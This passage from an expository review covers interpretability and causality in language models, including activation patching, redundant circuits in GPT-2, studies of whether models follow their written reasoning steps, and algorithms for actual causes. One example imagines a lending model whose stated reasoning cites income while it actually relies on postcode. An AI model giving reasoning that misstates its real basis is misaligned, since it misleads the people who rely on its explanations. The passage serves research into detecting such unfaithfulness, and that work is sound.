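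Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two sets of connections in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 members and only 96 in common. Each set could complete sentences like the one about Mary perfectly with every other connection switched off. But deleting either set from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the sets were overdetermining causes, like the two hunters' bullets, the other set should have kept the model working. This may be because the 96 shared connections are essential. The search also favoured sets whose removal does the most harm.

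The same study found three connections that behave like the voting machine. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three form a single path from input to output, so if only that path mattered, removing one connection should have lowered accuracy as much as removing two. Guessing would give 50%, so removing two must have pushed the model towards the wrong name rather than merely leaving it to guess.

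Yavuz's study shows how easy it is to confuse redundancy with its opposite. Small models were asked questions that involved an intermediate step. In one, the intermediate step was "Simba" and the answer was "Scar", both characters in *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched all 4,096 possible subsets with activations from the intermediate question. Patching all twelve changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone.

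The *change* to "Simba" had more than one sufficient cause, but that doesn't mean the original answer did. If patching either subset is enough to lose "Scar", that answer depended on both, as a fire in damp wood depends on both the lightning and the match. The pattern was more common when the model was less confident, which makes sense if many neurons each add a little to the score and a narrow lead is easy to overturn.

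### Patching a step or editing its text

Patching can also test whether a model uses the steps it has written down. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about made-up names and questions that took two to six lookups to answer. The model had to write the result of each lookup as a numbered step. For every step, they prepared a version of the problem in which one changed fact led to a different name, and worked out the final answer that would follow. They counted an intervention as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer.

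To patch a step, they recorded the network's internal state where the model wrote the alternative name, put it in the matching place in the original run, and let the model continue. To edit the text, they replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of a step | 88.2% |
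| Patch the state at a step (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patch the state at a random place | 11.3% |
| Patch the relevant fact in the prompt | 83% |

When the same steps were tested both ways, 111 responded only to the text edit and 14 only to the patch. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how often written steps matter, but this doesn't follow, because the two interventions change different things. As the model writes, it can read an earlier word's internal state at every layer. Editing the text changes that word at all layers, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the text and in the lower layers, where the model can still read it. If the answer changes with the edit but not the patch, it may depend on the written name through those lower layers.

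Patching can also fail for technical reasons, such as when two names have different numbers of tokens. The researchers treat the 83% figure for patching a fact in the prompt as an upper limit on what is achievable. Text editing exceeded that figure, so 83% can't be a limit on how many answers depend on a step.

The results also depend on the layer. By layer 20, patching a step no longer had an effect, presumably because the model had already retrieved the relevant information from it. Someone who tested only that layer would wrongly conclude that the written steps had no causal role. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of text edits, and the rate for patches fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. Both models are small and from the same family, and results on artificial lookups may not generalize to ordinary reasoning.

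Text edits have much less effect when a model has another way to reach the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve models on tasks where a written checklist or record of steps fully determines the correct result. The largest, Qwen3-235B, graded chemistry answers by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. Its grade matched the checklist 83% of the time, both before and after the researchers edited the checklist. When it predicted a short program's output, its prediction matched its written record of the program's steps 74% of the time before the researchers edited the record and 17% after. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output again.

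A model that ignores a false record may still have used the original one. But the finding matters to a doctor or teacher who corrects a model's checklist and expects the conclusion to change. The models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. Having a separate tool do the final calculation largely solved the problem, since the tool can use only the checklist.

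Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, seem to contradict the lookup results. They replaced the internal states at a model's reasoning with states from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely the answer became. They did the same at random other places. Apart from some cut-offs for very small effects, their score for each layer is

$$\frac{\text{drop at the reasoning} - \text{drop elsewhere}}{\text{drop at the reasoning} + \text{drop elsewhere}},$$

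with negative values set to zero. Qwen3-4B, the same model that followed 76.9% of patches on the lookups, scored zero at every layer.

A score of zero doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, because the score is also zero if both patches do equally severe damage. The questions also differed, in that they were yes-or-no questions the model might have been able to answer without reasoning, in which case it had a backup. The researchers warn that a model may have moved information from its reasoning to other places before the layer they patch, but this doesn't easily explain a zero at the earliest layers. Their table also gives identical figures for two unrelated models, which looks like a copying error.

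### Concepts behind the reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether models use the same internal concepts when they answer directly as when they write out their reasoning first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into features that people can often interpret as concepts, to record which concepts were active in five models under each condition. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

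Removing shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other concepts had almost none. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect, since above-average overlap made an above-average effect only 8% more likely. Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

The test is better evidence about the direct answer than about the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used only cases in which the model gave the same answer both times, and examined it just before it answered, so some of the shared concepts may just represent the answer. A lending model that used only the postcode would probably have a concept like "refuse" active in both runs. Removing that concept would make a refusal less likely, and the model would seem faithful even if its reasoning mentioned only income.

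Yeo and colleagues make a similar comparison for explanations that follow an answer. They patch a model's internal states one at a time and check whether the states that affect the answer also affect the explanation. Looking for common causes is sensible, but a model can produce an explanation from the same internal states as its answer and still describe those states wrongly.

### Computing actual causes

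We could also apply the Halpern–Pearl definition directly instead of adapting the but-for test. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every smallest cause of a network's prediction under the 2015 version of the definition. In the paper's example, a bank's network rates an applicant as high-risk from five yes-or-no facts, including high income, high expenses and negative cash flow. Some of these facts affect others, so the algorithm needs a structural model of the applicant's finances as well as the network.

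Each fact can be changed, frozen at its actual value, or left to respond to the others, so 28 facts have $3^{28}$ combinations, or about 23 trillion. For each group of combinations, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest output the network could give, and discards the group if the prediction could not change within that range. It could handle 28 facts within three minutes, but with 30 facts it finished only about two thirds of the cases in that time.

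In a case study of a US food assistance programme, treating the facts as independent instead of using the structural model more than doubled the typical number of reported causes. According to the structural model, 14.9% of those causes were spurious. This figure is reliable only if the model is correct, which Strobel and colleagues assume.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) treat the inputs as independent to explain why a simulated self-driving car crashed. They look for a smallest set of obstacles that would have produced the crash without the others. An exact search takes too long when there are many obstacles, so they also offer a faster, approximate one. If either of two obstacles would have been enough to produce the crash, a smallest set contains only one of them, so the explanation leaves out the other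 even if both contributed.

Both methods treat the network as a single step from inputs to output, so telling the two lending models apart would require variables for the network's internal parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be $3^{144}$ combinations to consider, a 69-digit number.
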